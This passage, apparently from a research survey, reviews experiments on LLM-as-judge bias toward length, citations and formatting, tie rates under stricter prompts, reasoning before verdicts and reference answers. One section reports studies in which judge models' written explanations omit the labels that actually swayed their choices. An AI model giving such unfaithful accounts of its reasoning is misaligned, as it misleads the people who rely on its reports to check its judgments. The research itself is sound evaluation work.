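A simpler possibility is that a warning tells the judge what to disregard but doesn't help it find the better answer. Yang and colleagues have the most direct evidence for this. GPT-4o scored 0.716 on their length pairs, 0.764 when told only whether their detector had classified its verdict as biased, and 0.912 when also shown the detector's reasoning. That reasoning often covers more than bias. In one example, the detector works through a problem about two cousins' ages, finds the mistake in the longer answer and identifies the correct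 one, so the judge is also given the solution.

Once warned, a judge can discount a fake citation immediately, but it still has to find the arithmetic mistake in a long or neatly formatted solution. The results from Yin and colleagues follow this pattern. Extra reasoning alone is not enough either, because Claude's generic review included step-by-step reasoning and still helped very little with length. A better test would give the judge a warning and room to write out its working in a single call, on pairs where the longer answer is correct as often as the shorter one.

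## When an instruction to ignore style hides real differences

An instruction to ignore style can reduce a judge's measured bias, moving the signed bias score towards zero, either because the judge begins to choose by content or because it declares more ties. In September 2026, Zhao and colleagues tested how many real differences in quality judges mark as ties as the instruction becomes stricter.

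### When a tie is the right verdict

A tie is correct when two answers have the same content and differ only in presentation. It can also be reasonable when one answer is slightly better but people see no clear winner, which Zhao and colleagues call a calibrated tie. When people agree that one answer is better, a tie is an error, and the judge has lost resolution. Zhao and colleagues measure resolution as

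Δ = P(better answer wins) − P(worse answer wins)

A judge that picks the better answer in 70% of pairs and ties on the rest scores 0.70. A judge that never ties, and picks the better answer in 85% of pairs and the worse one in 15%, also scores 0.70. The two judges are equally useful to a program that needs a winner, because breaking the first judge's ties with a coin toss would also give the better answer in 85% of pairs.

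Ties do the most damage when a program has to pick one answer from several. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 scored answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 different values. With four answers to choose from, at least two shared the top score 99% of the time, so the choice was effectively random. On 7,000 pairs, comparing the answers directly cut the tie rate from 59.8% to 3.9%, so the judge could often tell apart answers it had scored equally. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) also found, with three judges, that the tie rate depended on the scoring format and hardly at all on the judge.

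Some judges declare too many ties even in direct comparisons. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models that compared text passages for relevance declared ties in about 24% to 45% of cases, though they rarely chose the worse passage. Combining verdicts from both answer orders can add ties.

### Pairs with and without a real gap

Zhao and colleagues took most of their material from HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require linking several facts. In each pair, one answer had citation-like features, such as source titles, citation markers or blocks of quoted evidence, and the other was plain. The judge could choose either answer or declare a tie.

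In 200 pairs, the display added no new facts. In one of them, the question is whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. Both answers say yes and give the same evidence, so the correct verdict is a tie, even though one answer repeats the source sentences in a citation block.

In 100 moderate-gap pairs, both answers reach the right conclusion, but the one with citations leaves out or weakens a necessary link. For example, both answers say that the descendants of the Black Seminoles settled in Coahuila, Mexico. The plain answer gives evidence about the Mascogos and explains how they are connected to the Black Seminoles, while the one with citations omits the connection. In 100 soft-gap pairs, both answers share the main evidence, and the plain one is only a little more specific.

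Two graduate students compared the answers without knowing which verdict the researchers expected. On the moderate-gap pairs, both preferred the plain answer in 91 of 100 cases and called the other nine ties. On the soft-gap pairs, both preferred the plain answer in only one case, and at least one of them called a tie in 96. Two annotators are few, but the researchers had removed a step from the worse answers in the moderate-gap pairs, so that gap doesn't depend on taste alone.

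### Five prompts, from a plain question to a forced tie

The judges worked through five prompts of increasing strictness:

1. The plain question asks which answer is better overall and allows a tie if they are equally good.
2. The citation warning tells the judge not to prefer an answer merely because it looks cited or sourced.
3. The ignore-style prompt tells the judge to ignore citation formatting, source labels, length and polish unless they affect correctness or necessary information.
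4. The correctness-first prompt asks about correctness, then lets the judge use relevant support or more specific reasoning to break a tie.
5. The forced-tie prompt requires a tie whenever both answers reach the same correct conclusion, even if their supporting detail or reasoning differs.

Zhao and colleagues include the forced-tie prompt as a stress test and do not recommend it. Because it effectively instructs the judge to tie on every moderate-gap pair, a high tie rate with this prompt mostly shows that the judge followed the instruction. The ignore-style and correctness-first prompts are more informative because they resemble instructions that developers use.

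### Less bias on equal answers, more ties on unequal ones

With the plain question, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations in 85.8% of verdicts on the equal-content pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash in 47.2%. With a strict prompt, all three correctly declared a tie every time. The preference also appeared in 1,000 more natural pairs with matching conclusions, where GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 93.5% of the time, Claude 22.8% and DeepSeek 24.6%.

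On the soft-gap pairs, the plain question led GPT-5.5 to choose the slightly worse answer, which had citations, in 50.5% of verdicts, DeepSeek in 24.5% and Claude in 10.0%. The citation warning cut all three figures to 0%, so the stricter prompts could not reduce these errors further and mainly added ties. GPT-5.5's ties, for example, rose from 78.5% of soft-gap verdicts with the citation warning to 99.5% with the ignore-style prompt. These extra ties did little harm, since people had mostly called the same pairs ties.

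The instruction to ignore style hides real differences in the moderate-gap pairs. The table gives the percentage of each judge's verdicts that were ties, including two smaller models with publicly available weights.

| Prompt | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen2.5-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Citation warning | 0.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 |
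| Ignore-style | 1.0 | 9.0 | 17.0 | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Correctness-first | 1.0 | 28.5 | 21.0 | 8.0 | 57.0 |
| Forced tie | 98.0 | 89.0 | 85.0 | 74.5 | 48.0 |

Nearly all the other verdicts went to the better answer. With the plain question, every judge chose the better answer at least 99.5% of the time, so the stricter prompts had almost no citation bias to correct on these pairs. With the correctness-first prompt, Claude's resolution fell from 1.00 to 0.715. Breaking its ties at random would select the worse answer in about 14% of all pairs.

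These ties are more worrying because most of them fell on pairs where people had a preference. People called nine of the 100 pairs ties. Counted by pair, Claude tied on 42 with the correctness-first prompt and DeepSeek on 33, and each matched only about five of the human ties. Ties placed at random would have matched about four for Claude and three for DeepSeek, so the judges were not reserving ties for close cases.

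The correctness-first prompt explicitly allows the judge to prefer better-supported reasoning, so it should not have produced so many ties. It did so possibly because it only counts support that is "genuinely task-relevant", and a judge may decide that a missing step in the reasoning is irrelevant if the conclusion is right anyway.

How often a judge misses real differences also depends on the material. Zhao and colleagues made 50 more pairs of answers from FinQA, a set of questions about financial figures. In each pair, the worse answer skips a step, such as stating what number a percentage is based on. With the correctness-first prompt, Claude chose the better answer in 94% of these comparisons, compared with 71.5% on HotpotQA. DeepSeek did worse on FinQA, with 46% compared with 79.0% on HotpotQA.

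Rewording the prompts made little difference as long as their meaning stayed the same. On the FinQA pairs, Claude chose the better answer in 93% to 95% of comparisons with two paraphrases of the ignore-style prompt and in 91% with a paraphrase of the correctness-first prompt. A version that required a tie whenever the conclusions matched produced 100% ties. The outcome depends mainly on whether the instruction lets the judge prefer more complete reasoning when both conclusions are correct.

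A test on plainly wrong answers would miss this loss, because a judge can keep rejecting wrong answers even as it stops distinguishing a complete explanation from an incomplete one. Zhao and colleagues tested judges on 150 pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. With the two-call method described below, they report accuracy of 97.7% for GPT-5.5, 98.0% for Claude and 93.0% for DeepSeek. They also report that accuracy mostly stayed high with the stricter single-call prompts.

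### Rewriting both answers before judging them

Zhao and colleagues also tested a remedy called TRACE, in which the judge removes citations in a separate step before giving its verdict. In the first call, the judge reads both answers and records each one in fixed fields: the final answer, the supporting facts, the reasoning that connects them, any missing or weakened support, any unsupported claims and any remaining uncertainty. The judge leaves out or masks source titles, bracketed citations, passage numbers and the number of sources.

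In the second call, the judge sees only the question and the two records. It compares their correctness, support and reasoning, and declares a tie if they are equally good. An earlier version kept only what mattered for correctness and could lose differences in support, so the fields for reasoning and missing evidence are essential.

With the two-call method, judges chose the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of verdicts on the moderate-gap pairs, depending on the judge, and never chose the worse one. On the equal-content pairs, the three commercial judges declared a tie every time. The method also corrected a small ranking of question-answering systems. With the plain question, GPT-5.5 gave 98.2 points out of 100 to a system that wrote full answers with citations and 66.6 to one that wrote full answers without them. With the two-call method, the scores were 83.2 and 83.0.

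The two-call method used about four times as many tokens as a single call and cost 5.3 to 5.9 times as much, or $18.60 to $21.60 per 1,000 comparisons at GPT-5.5 prices. With the mild, one-sentence citation warning, the five judges did just as well on the moderate-gap pairs, choosing the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of verdicts. The warning may leave more bias on equal answers, for which Zhao and colleagues give results only for the plain, strict and two-call procedures. A developer still has good reason to try it before paying for a second call.

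Rewriting can also introduce errors. When DeepSeek compared full answers with and without citations, it declared 395 ties in 400 comparisons using the plain question but only 372 using the two-call method. Most of the new non-tie verdicts favored the answer with citations. The records for two equivalent answers must sometimes have differed enough for DeepSeek to pick a winner.

The fixed fields suit factual questions, but they have no place for tone, humor or ease of reading. If the answers were travel posts or eulogies, the records would leave out much of what makes one better than the other. The first call also does part of the judging, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge. Its input includes the original citations, and once its output notes that one answer lacks a necessary fact, the second call adds little to the judgment. The high scores therefore do not prove that hiding the citations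 helped.

### Does the same loss occur with length?

Zhao and colleagues varied citations, so applying their results to length is an inference. In one control, they added filler to an answer without citations, and the padded answer lost 99.5% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.5, 99.8% by Claude and 92.2% by DeepSeek. Extra length therefore cannot explain why citations helped answers win with the same judges. Source titles seem to matter more, since an answer with only titles added won 58.8% of comparisons judged by GPT-5.5.

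The padded pairs show a strong preference for the shorter answer. Lukassen and colleagues found similar harshness towards padding in other judges from 2026. The ignore-style and correctness-first prompts both mention length, but the study reports no results for padded answers under either prompt.

A similar loss is plausible, because leaving out a reasoning step usually makes an answer shorter, and a judge told to disregard length might treat the missing step as only a difference in length. But the length warning that Yin and colleagues tested barely changed accuracy, so a mild warning may do little harm as well as little good. A developer could test this by deleting one necessary step from each of a set of good answers, then counting ties with and without the instruction.

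### When the user asks for a length or format

Sometimes length or format is part of what the user asked for. A two-sentence answer is better than a five-sentence one if the user asked for two sentences, and a table is better than prose if the user asked for a table. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that users sometimes ask for longer, more detailed answers. In these cases, a judge that follows the instruction to "ignore length and style" will overlook a failure to follow the user's instructions.

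Some current prompts contain this conflict. In *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026), the judge must decide whether an answer succeeded at a task, sometimes using extra criteria, without letting length influence the decision. If the task has a word limit, the judge cannot follow both instructions.

Many requests leave the length open. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which could call for a few sentences or several pages. The paper adds a word limit to the request and uses a program to count the words. An answer over the limit loses automatically. If both answers are within the limit, a judge compares them and sees only the request without the limit, so it never has to weigh length against quality. *Separating Constraint Compliance from Semantic Accuracy*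 (2025) similarly scores compliance with a word limit separately from the accuracy of the explanation.

A program can count words, but it cannot easily check whether a tone is formal or an explanation suits a beginner. Judges are unreliable at checking such requirements one by one. In *MCJudgeBench* (Lee, Koh and colleagues, 2026), people labeled 653 requirements as met, partly met or missed. One request was for two sentences without the letter "e", and the answer had two sentences but used the letter. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 85.8% of the labels, while marking every requirement as met would have matched 85.0%. The judges caught some failures but often marked partly met requirements as fully met.

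Showing the judge a whole document may make this worse. In *LIFT* (2026), people found 78 violations in 305 checks of single requirements. When Gemma-4-31B saw the full request and answer, it accepted 292 of the 305, so it missed at least 65 violations.

Judges seem to rank answers more like humans do when they check each requirement on a list. In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely judges' rankings matched human ones, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Gemini-3-Flash scored 0.572 when it checked each requirement and 0.513 when it compared whole answers, and GLM-4.6 scored 0.422 and 0.270 respectively. The judges were generally better at checking counts and formats than style.

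Here is an invented example. A user asks for a table comparing three phone plans by price, data and contract length, followed by a two-sentence recommendation. Answer A does exactly that. Answer B gives the same facts and recommends the same plan, but in four paragraphs with no table. A judge that has been told to ignore length and formatting could reasonably call this a tie. A better instruction would be:

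> First list any length, format or tone the user asked for, and check whether each answer provides it. Count a missed request against an answer. Otherwise, do not reward or penalize length, headings, bullet points or citations in themselves. If one answer includes a relevant fact or reasoning step that the other lacks, count that in its favor, even if both reach the same conclusion. Declare a tie only if the answers are equally good on all these points.

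With this instruction, the judge should choose answer A because the user asked for a table and two sentences. If the user had asked only which plan was cheapest, the table would give answer A no advantage. This wording is untested, so a developer would need to check that the judge declares a tie when answers are equal but not when they are unequal.

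## Reasoning before the verdict

A developer can also require the judge to write out its analysis before giving a verdict, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. Developers hope that having to examine both answers will make the judge rely less on first impressions such as length and formatting.

### How the analysis can change the verdict

A language model writes one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and on everything the model has already written. If the judge writes an analysis R before its verdict V, the probability of a verdict is

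P(V | x, C) = Σ_R P(R | x, C) · P(V | x, C, R)

where x and C are again the material to judge and its context, and the sum runs over every analysis the judge might write. If the analysis notes an arithmetic error in answer A, a verdict for B becomes more likely. But the same model writes the analysis, so a bias can enter there and carry over into the verdict.

If the judge gives its verdict before its explanation, the explanation can't affect the verdict, and the judge will tend to justify the choice it has already made. Many evaluation prompts ask for this order implicitly, for example by requesting a data record with a "verdict" field followed by a "reason" field. A developer who wants the reasoning to affect the verdict has to put the "reason" field first.

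Models with built-in reasoning are trained to write out their reasoning at length before the visible reply. This reasoning comes before the verdict even when the reply begins with the verdict, so a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning may add little.

### Less style bias, but no less length bias

One remedy that Soumik tested on five judges from 2025 was a prompt that required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The baseline prompt already asked for reasons along with the verdict, so the experiment measures the added effect of requiring the analysis first. Each cell in the table gives the baseline figure, then the figure for the step-by-step prompt.

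| Judge | Length bias (50 expansion pairs) | Agreement with humans on MT-Bench | Accuracy on LLMBar | Ties in 400 MT-Bench pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 → +0.40 | 66.0% → 66.2% | 83.5% → 83.5% | 12 → 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 → +0.06 | 58.0% → 65.2% | 74.0% → 87.0% | 98 → 14 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 → +0.26 | 65.0% → 65.4% | 73.4% → 76.4% | 14 → 42 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 → +0.46 | 65.0% → 66.0% | 66.5% → 70.5% | 14 → 16 |
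| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 → +0.32 | 63.5% → 65.5% | 80.0% → 83.0% | 17 → 19 |

Reasoning reduced the preference for markdown. Claude Sonnet 4's style bias fell from 0.68 to 0.49 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.76 to 0.60. Soumik gives individual figures for only these two judges, but reports that reasoning reduced style bias more than the other strategies. If we treat the two runs as independent, each drop is only about 1.6 times its standard error, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Both judges still favored markdown far more than the two people who read 30 of the pairs, whose choices correspond to a score of about +0.14.

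Length bias didn't fall for any judge, and it moved towards the longer answer for four of the five. Llama's change of 0.02 could come from a single verdict. GPT-4o's change was 0.30, but its standard error could be as high as 0.20. GPT-4o scored a similar +0.28 when Soumik combined reasoning with a rubric and an order swap, which makes chance a less likely explanation. These results are stronger evidence that reasoning doesn't reduce length bias than that it increases it. Soumik found no strategy that reduced length bias across all the judges.

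The judges could still recognize a complete answer. With reasoning, they chose it over the truncated version in 92% to 100% of cases.

### Claude's higher agreement and fewer ties

Only Claude Sonnet 4 clearly agreed with people more often after reasoning, matching 261 of the 400 MT-Bench labels, up from 232. Soumik makes conflicting statements about whether this gain survives correction for 20 comparisons, apparently because the paper uses two statistical tests. The gain's p-value is the third smallest in each test, so it must be below 0.05/18, or about 0.0028, to survive. It is below that threshold in a regression (p = 0.0009) but not in a simpler test that counts the pairs on which only one of the two prompts was right (p = 0.004).

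With reasoning, Claude's ties also fell from 98 to 14. People had called 97 of the pairs ties, so Claude's original total nearly matched theirs, though Soumik does not report how many of the ties were on the same pairs. With reasoning, Claude matched at least 247 of the 303 labels on which people had picked a winner (82%), but it missed at least 83 of the 97 human ties. The change helps a program that needs a winner but hurts a developer who wants to know whether two models are equally good.

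Some of the gain may come from declaring fewer ties. If Claude had originally placed its 98 ties at random, about 24 would have matched human ties. Replacing all 98 with coin tosses would have lost those 24 matches and added about 37 on the other pairs. That net gain of about 13 would account for just under half of the 29 matches Claude gained. If Claude's ties matched the human ones more often than chance, coin tosses would explain less of the gain, or none.

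The same question arises on LLMBar, where Claude gained 13 percentage points. LLMBar has no true ties, so a judge can raise its accuracy just by picking a winner more often instead of calling a tie. Soumik gives no tie counts for LLMBar but has released the individual results, so other researchers could count them.

For the other four judges, agreement on MT-Bench rose by two points or less, which is below the four to five points that Soumik's sample could reliably detect. Soumik recommends reasoning as the default for a judge that the developer has not tested, because it raised agreement for every judge. That is reasonable advice for improving agreement, but GPT-4o's agreement rose by only 0.4 points while its length score went from neutral to +0.26.

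### Built-in reasoning and padded wrong answers

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) reached a more favorable conclusion about length in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*. They used three small Qwen 3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Developers can switch these models' built-in reasoning on or off, so the judge received the same prompt with reasoning and without it.

The pairs come from RewardBench, a benchmark with a known better answer in each pair, and the judges evaluated every pair in both orders. Reasoning raised the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.1% to 78.8% on Chat Hard, a category that includes pairs from LLMBar, and from 77.1% to 96.1% on mathematics and code. On ordinary chat, accuracy rose only from 95.1% to 96.1%. Averaged over the four categories, reasoning added 10.5 points and used 1.82 times as much computation. The smallest model stayed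 below 50% on Chat Hard even with reasoning, so a judge needs a certain level of ability before reasoning helps it with difficult pairs.

To test length bias, Jayarao and colleagues padded only the worse answer in each pair. They borrowed the padding method from the CALM benchmark, which Ye and colleagues introduced in *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024). They tested only the 4-billion-parameter judge, and only on pairs with a verifiable answer. The judge scored 73.86 without reasoning and 83.48 with it.

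Length had the lowest score of the six biases in the study, both with and without reasoning. However, the length score covers only Chat Hard and the mathematics and code category, while the others also include the easier chat and safety pairs. Over the same two categories, answer order scored 74.6 without reasoning, almost as low as length. With reasoning, length was the hardest case, scoring nearly five points below answer order, which rose to 88.2.

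Without reasoning, the judge's low length score also comes mostly from Chat Hard, where the judge scored 59.45, compared with 88.28 on mathematics and code. In Chat Hard, the worse answer is often attractive but fails to do what the user asked. Jayarao and colleagues suggest that a judge without reasoning often relies on surface features when the differences are this subtle.

Jayarao and colleagues call these scores consistency in the text and accuracy in a table caption, so it is unclear exactly what they measure. If they measure consistency, they give the share of verdicts that stayed the same after padding. The study reports no repeated run like the one Lukassen and colleagues used to correct for random changes, so the verdicts of a judge that reasons may simply vary less from run to run.

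Reasoning raised average accuracy on unpadded pairs in the same two categories from 68.6% to 87.4%, a gain of 18.8 points. With padding, the score rose from 73.86 to 83.48, a gain of 9.6. If the padded scores are also accuracy, padding seems to have reduced the benefit of reasoning, although the padded pairs were a different sample. Whether or not they are accuracy, their rise doesn't show that the judge gave less credit for length.

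Built-in reasoning may also make a judge sensitive to phrases that imitate reflection, such as "wait, let me think". *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that such phrases shifted the verdicts of judges with built-in reasoning.

### Why the two studies disagree about length

The answers in Soumik's expansion pairs have equal content, while Jayarao and colleagues padded an answer that was already worse. Reasoning can therefore affect the two studies' results differently.

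A judge picks a padded, worse answer over a better one when the extra credit it gives for length exceeds the extra credit it gives for better content. If two answers have equal content, any extra credit for length favors the longer one.

As an invented example, suppose that without reasoning q = 0.5 and λ = 1, so the judge picks the padded worse answer. With reasoning, the judge finds the error in that answer, and q rises to 3 while λ rises to 1.5. The judge now chooses correctly, but it is more biased on equal-content pairs, because q is still zero there and λ has grown. Reasoning could therefore improve the Qwen judge's verdicts and push GPT-4o towards longer answers without contradiction.

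The studies also differ in that Soumik changed the prompt for large commercial models and Llama, while Jayarao and colleagues switched on trained reasoning in a small model. Their test would also have rewarded a judge that merely distrusted long answers. Testing the same judge with reasoning on both kinds of pair would show how much of the disagreement comes from the material, but neither study did this.

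### Explanations that leave out the cause

If the written reasoning revealed a judge's bias, a developer could read it and discard the affected verdicts. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) tested whether judges mention irrelevant information that affects their choice. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and 100 pairs of short stories. They labelled each answer with a sentence, for example that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950, and then swapped the labels.

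On the everyday questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer in 72% of pairs when it was labeled new and 42% when it was labeled old. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Flash were 58% and 42%. Source labels also affected Gemini, which chose the first story 83% of the time when that story was labeled as written by a human and the other by a language model, and 61% when the labels were swapped. Several other shifts were only three to seven points, which could be chance with 100 pairs.

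None of the judges' explanations mentioned a label. They cited qualities such as clarity, fluency and completeness. Some use of the labels might be justified, since an expert's answer to a factual question is more likely to be right, but an accurate explanation would then have mentioned the expert.

The prompt asked for the choice first and "a brief explanation" second, so the study shows that explanations written after a verdict can leave out its cause, but it does not test reasoning written before the verdict. Marioriyad and colleagues cite evidence that such reasoning can also be misleading. Turpin and colleagues found that models biased towards an answer wrote step-by-step reasoning that justified it without revealing the influence.

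The labels in this study concerned date and source, not length. A length bias may be harder to spot, because the judge can praise extra words as detail, as GPT-3.5 did with a padded list. A developer would have to check the answer to know whether it deserved the praise.

### Writing down the evidence first

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) tested a stricter form of reasoning called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes short notes on the accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency of each summary of a document, quoting the passages that support them. It may not give a verdict yet or change the notes later. It then uses only the notes to score each summary from 0 to 5 on every criterion, adds up the scores and chooses the summary with the higher total.

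They compared this evidence-first prompt with a direct request for a verdict and with a prompt that named the four criteria. The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, much smaller than Soumik's. Most pairs were two paraphrases of the same summary. Two people checked 100 pairs, and one called 94 of them ties and the other 92, so a tie was usually the correct verdict.

In one test, Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary in each pair with redundant but fluent text. The table gives the range across the five judges. The first column of figures shows how much the share of verdicts for the padded summary increased, and the second shows the share of explanations whose wording fitted the padding, for example by praising detail.

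| Prompt | Increase for the padded summary | Explanations that fitted the padding |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4 to 11 points | 30% to 55% |
| Four criteria | 9 to 14 points | 48% to 70% |
| Evidence first | 0 to 2 points | 15% to 26% |

The prompt with criteria made the judges more susceptible to padding than the direct prompt did, and the evidence-first prompt almost removed the effect. Giving one summary a more confident tone produced the same pattern, with increases of 4 to 11 points under the direct prompt, 8 to 14 under the prompt with criteria and 0 to 2 under the evidence-first prompt. Of these studies, this one comes closest to directly testing whether structured reasoning increases length bias.

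Tapwal and colleagues describe the criteria condition as reasoning before the verdict, with notes and scores for each criterion. But the prompt they print has the judge give a verdict and then explain it in two to four sentences, with no instruction to write notes. If the judges received that prompt, the extra susceptibility came from naming the criteria, one of which was completeness, and not from reasoning first.

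The evidence-first prompt also succeeded partly because it led the judges to declare more ties. With no padding or labels, they declared ties on 82% to 94% of pairs using this prompt, on 71% to 84% using the criteria, and on none using the direct prompt. Most of those ties were correct because the summaries were nearly identical. On summaries that differ in quality, declaring ties this often would make a judge worse at telling them apart, as happened with the stricter instructions that Zhao and colleagues tested. Developers should therefore test the prompt on unequal pairs as well.

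Tapwal and colleagues also labeled one summary as a language model's work and the other as an older extraction program's, but these results are harder to interpret. With the direct prompt, Mistral-7B chose the first summary in 550 of 1,000 pairs without labels and in all 1,000 with them. Swapping the labels didn't change this result, so its choices can't have depended on which summary had which label. With the evidence-first prompt, the verdicts stayed almost unchanged in every label condition. The study reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs.

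### How reasoning could favor the longer answer

Soumik's result may occur because a judge writing an analysis lists the merits of each answer, and a longer answer gives it more to list. If a judge noted one merit for every 30 words, it would list about two for Soumik's average base answer of 64 words and six for the expanded one of 178. It would then base its verdict on an analysis with three times as much praise for the longer answer, even if several of the merits repeated the same point.

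This would also explain why reasoning helped with markdown. The markdown and plain versions contain the same facts, so the judge would list about the same merits for each, which might show it that only the formatting differs.

This explanation is a hypothesis that none of these studies tests directly. Soumik similarly suggests that the more elaborate prompts may lead judges to consider the longer answer more thorough. The explanations that Tapwal and colleagues collected also fit the hypothesis, subject to the reservation about their prompt. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro's length bias stayed at exactly +0.40, and careful analysis can also lead a judge to hold padding against an answer, as it did with GPT-4 in the padded-list example.

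A developer could test whether the number of merits a judge lists drives the bias by running one judge on the same expansion pairs with three prompts. The first would ask for a free analysis, the second for exactly two merits and two faults of each answer, and the third for only the facts or steps that one answer has and the other lacks. If the hypothesis is right, the free analysis should produce the highest length score. The test should also include truncation pairs and a count of ties as controls.

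## Giving the judge a reference answer

A judge that reasons before its verdict still has to work out which answer is right. The developer can make this easier by putting a reference answer to the same question in the prompt, for the judge to use like a teacher's answer key. Tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that this might reduce length bias, because GPT-4o improved most on their length pairs when given reasoning that often contained the solution.

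### Where the reference comes from and what the judge does with it

The reference can come from a person, a stronger model, or the judge itself, which answers the question before it sees the candidates. Human references cost the most. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, worked with experts in business and finance to write 160 questions with reference answers, and each question took about an hour. A stronger model is far cheaper. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, paid about $40 for 60,000 references from DeepSeek-V3. A judge that writes its own reference needs one extra call per question.

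The reference usually goes between the question and the candidate answers, labeled separately. Gu and colleagues, in their survey's notation, include it in the context C. Prompts differ in how they instruct the judge to use it. For single-answer scoring in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, Badshah and Sajjad (2024) had the judge read the question, one answer and the reference, then return true or false with an explanation. For pairs, Krumdick and colleagues told the judge that the reference is always correct and instructed the judge to begin by comparing both answers with the reference and identifying mistakes.

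Shi and colleagues wrote two prompts for comparing pairs of answers. The first, RefEval, tells the judge to check facts against the reference, see how closely each answer matches the reference's helpful and natural manner, and discourage content that goes beyond the reference. The second, RefMatch, asks only which answer "demonstrates closer similarity to the reference", in style as well as meaning.

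### Why a reference might reduce length bias

A reference answer gives the judge specific facts to check for. Without one, the judge has to estimate how much a complete answer should contain, and it can easily treat a longer answer as more complete. Suppose the reference contains three facts, and both a 64-word answer and its 178-word expansion include all three. A judge that counts matching facts would give both answers the same score.

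However, the judge may not count matches. The reference gives it no reason to prefer either version, so a judge biased towards long answers can still choose the longer one. A rule against content beyond the reference might make it choose the shorter one, but the rule would have caused that change, and the developer could have added a similar rule without a reference.

A reference answer helps more directly when one of the answers is wrong, because the judge can find the error by comparing the two answers with the reference. But as with reasoning, the judge may then choose correctly and still be just as biased toward longer answers.

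### References for mathematics and finance questions

Reference-guided judging became common through MT-Bench. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that judges were poor at grading mathematics, reasoning and coding answers, and that giving them reference answers written by a model improved their agreement with people. MT-Bench has since supplied GPT-4's answers as references for its mathematics and reasoning questions by default.

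Krumdick and colleagues checked those references and found 15 of the 40 wrong or inconsistent. In one question, the task is to find the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The correct area is 3, but a missing minus sign in the reference leads to an area of 0 and the conclusion that the three points lie on a line.

They corrected the 15 faulty references and added their 160 business and finance questions. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three analysts marked each answer correct or incorrect. After dropping the 13% of cases without a clear majority, the researchers formed 604 pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. Five of the models then acted as judges, writing out their reasoning before each verdict. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie if its two verdicts differed.

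Krumdick and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = 1 − (1 − p_o)/(1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching verdicts and p_e is the share expected by chance. If chance would produce 50% agreement and the judge reaches 85%, then κ = 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The table gives kappa for the pairs, first overall and then on questions the judge had answered incorrectly.

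| Judge | All: no reference | All: its own | All: human | Judge wrong: no reference | Judge wrong: its own | Judge wrong: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Phi-4 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.65 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.41 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

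Human-written references raised agreement for every judge by a wide margin. References written by the judge itself helped overall, but on questions the judge couldn't answer, kappa fell for all five judges. Each drop was small compared with its margin of error, but a drop is what one would expect, since the judge was comparing both answers with a wrong one.

On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, its own reference raised kappa from 0.51 to 0.78, and the human reference raised it only a little further, to 0.86. GPT-4o could solve these problems, but apparently didn't make full use of that ability when it compared two answers without first writing its own solution. Self-written references were much less helpful in single-answer scoring, where kappa on these questions rose from 0.46 to 0.52 for GPT-4o and fell from 0.62 to 0.54 for Llama.

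Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong judge with references written by a model. This holds when judges grade single answers, where Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with human references and GPT-4o scored 0.52 with its own. It doesn't hold when they compare pairs of answers, where Qwen scored 0.56 and GPT-4o scored 0.64.

Some of the gain from human references probably comes from giving the judges the same references that the analysts had already used to mark the answers. The analysts had instructions to treat each reference as correct. If a reference included a step, both the analysts and the judges could treat that step as necessary, while a judge without the reference had to guess whether it was. The judges are all models from 2024, and a newer judge will be able to answer more of these questions itself, so it should need the human reference less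 often.

### Telling the judge how to use the reference

Shi and colleagues tested references on a wider range of material, including ordinary chat, summaries and rewriting tasks. GPT-4o wrote the references, and 11 weaker open models acted as judges. The judge had to choose one answer from each pair, with no tie option and no explanation. The researchers counted a verdict as accurate if it matched the human preference, and averaged accuracy over both orders of the answers.

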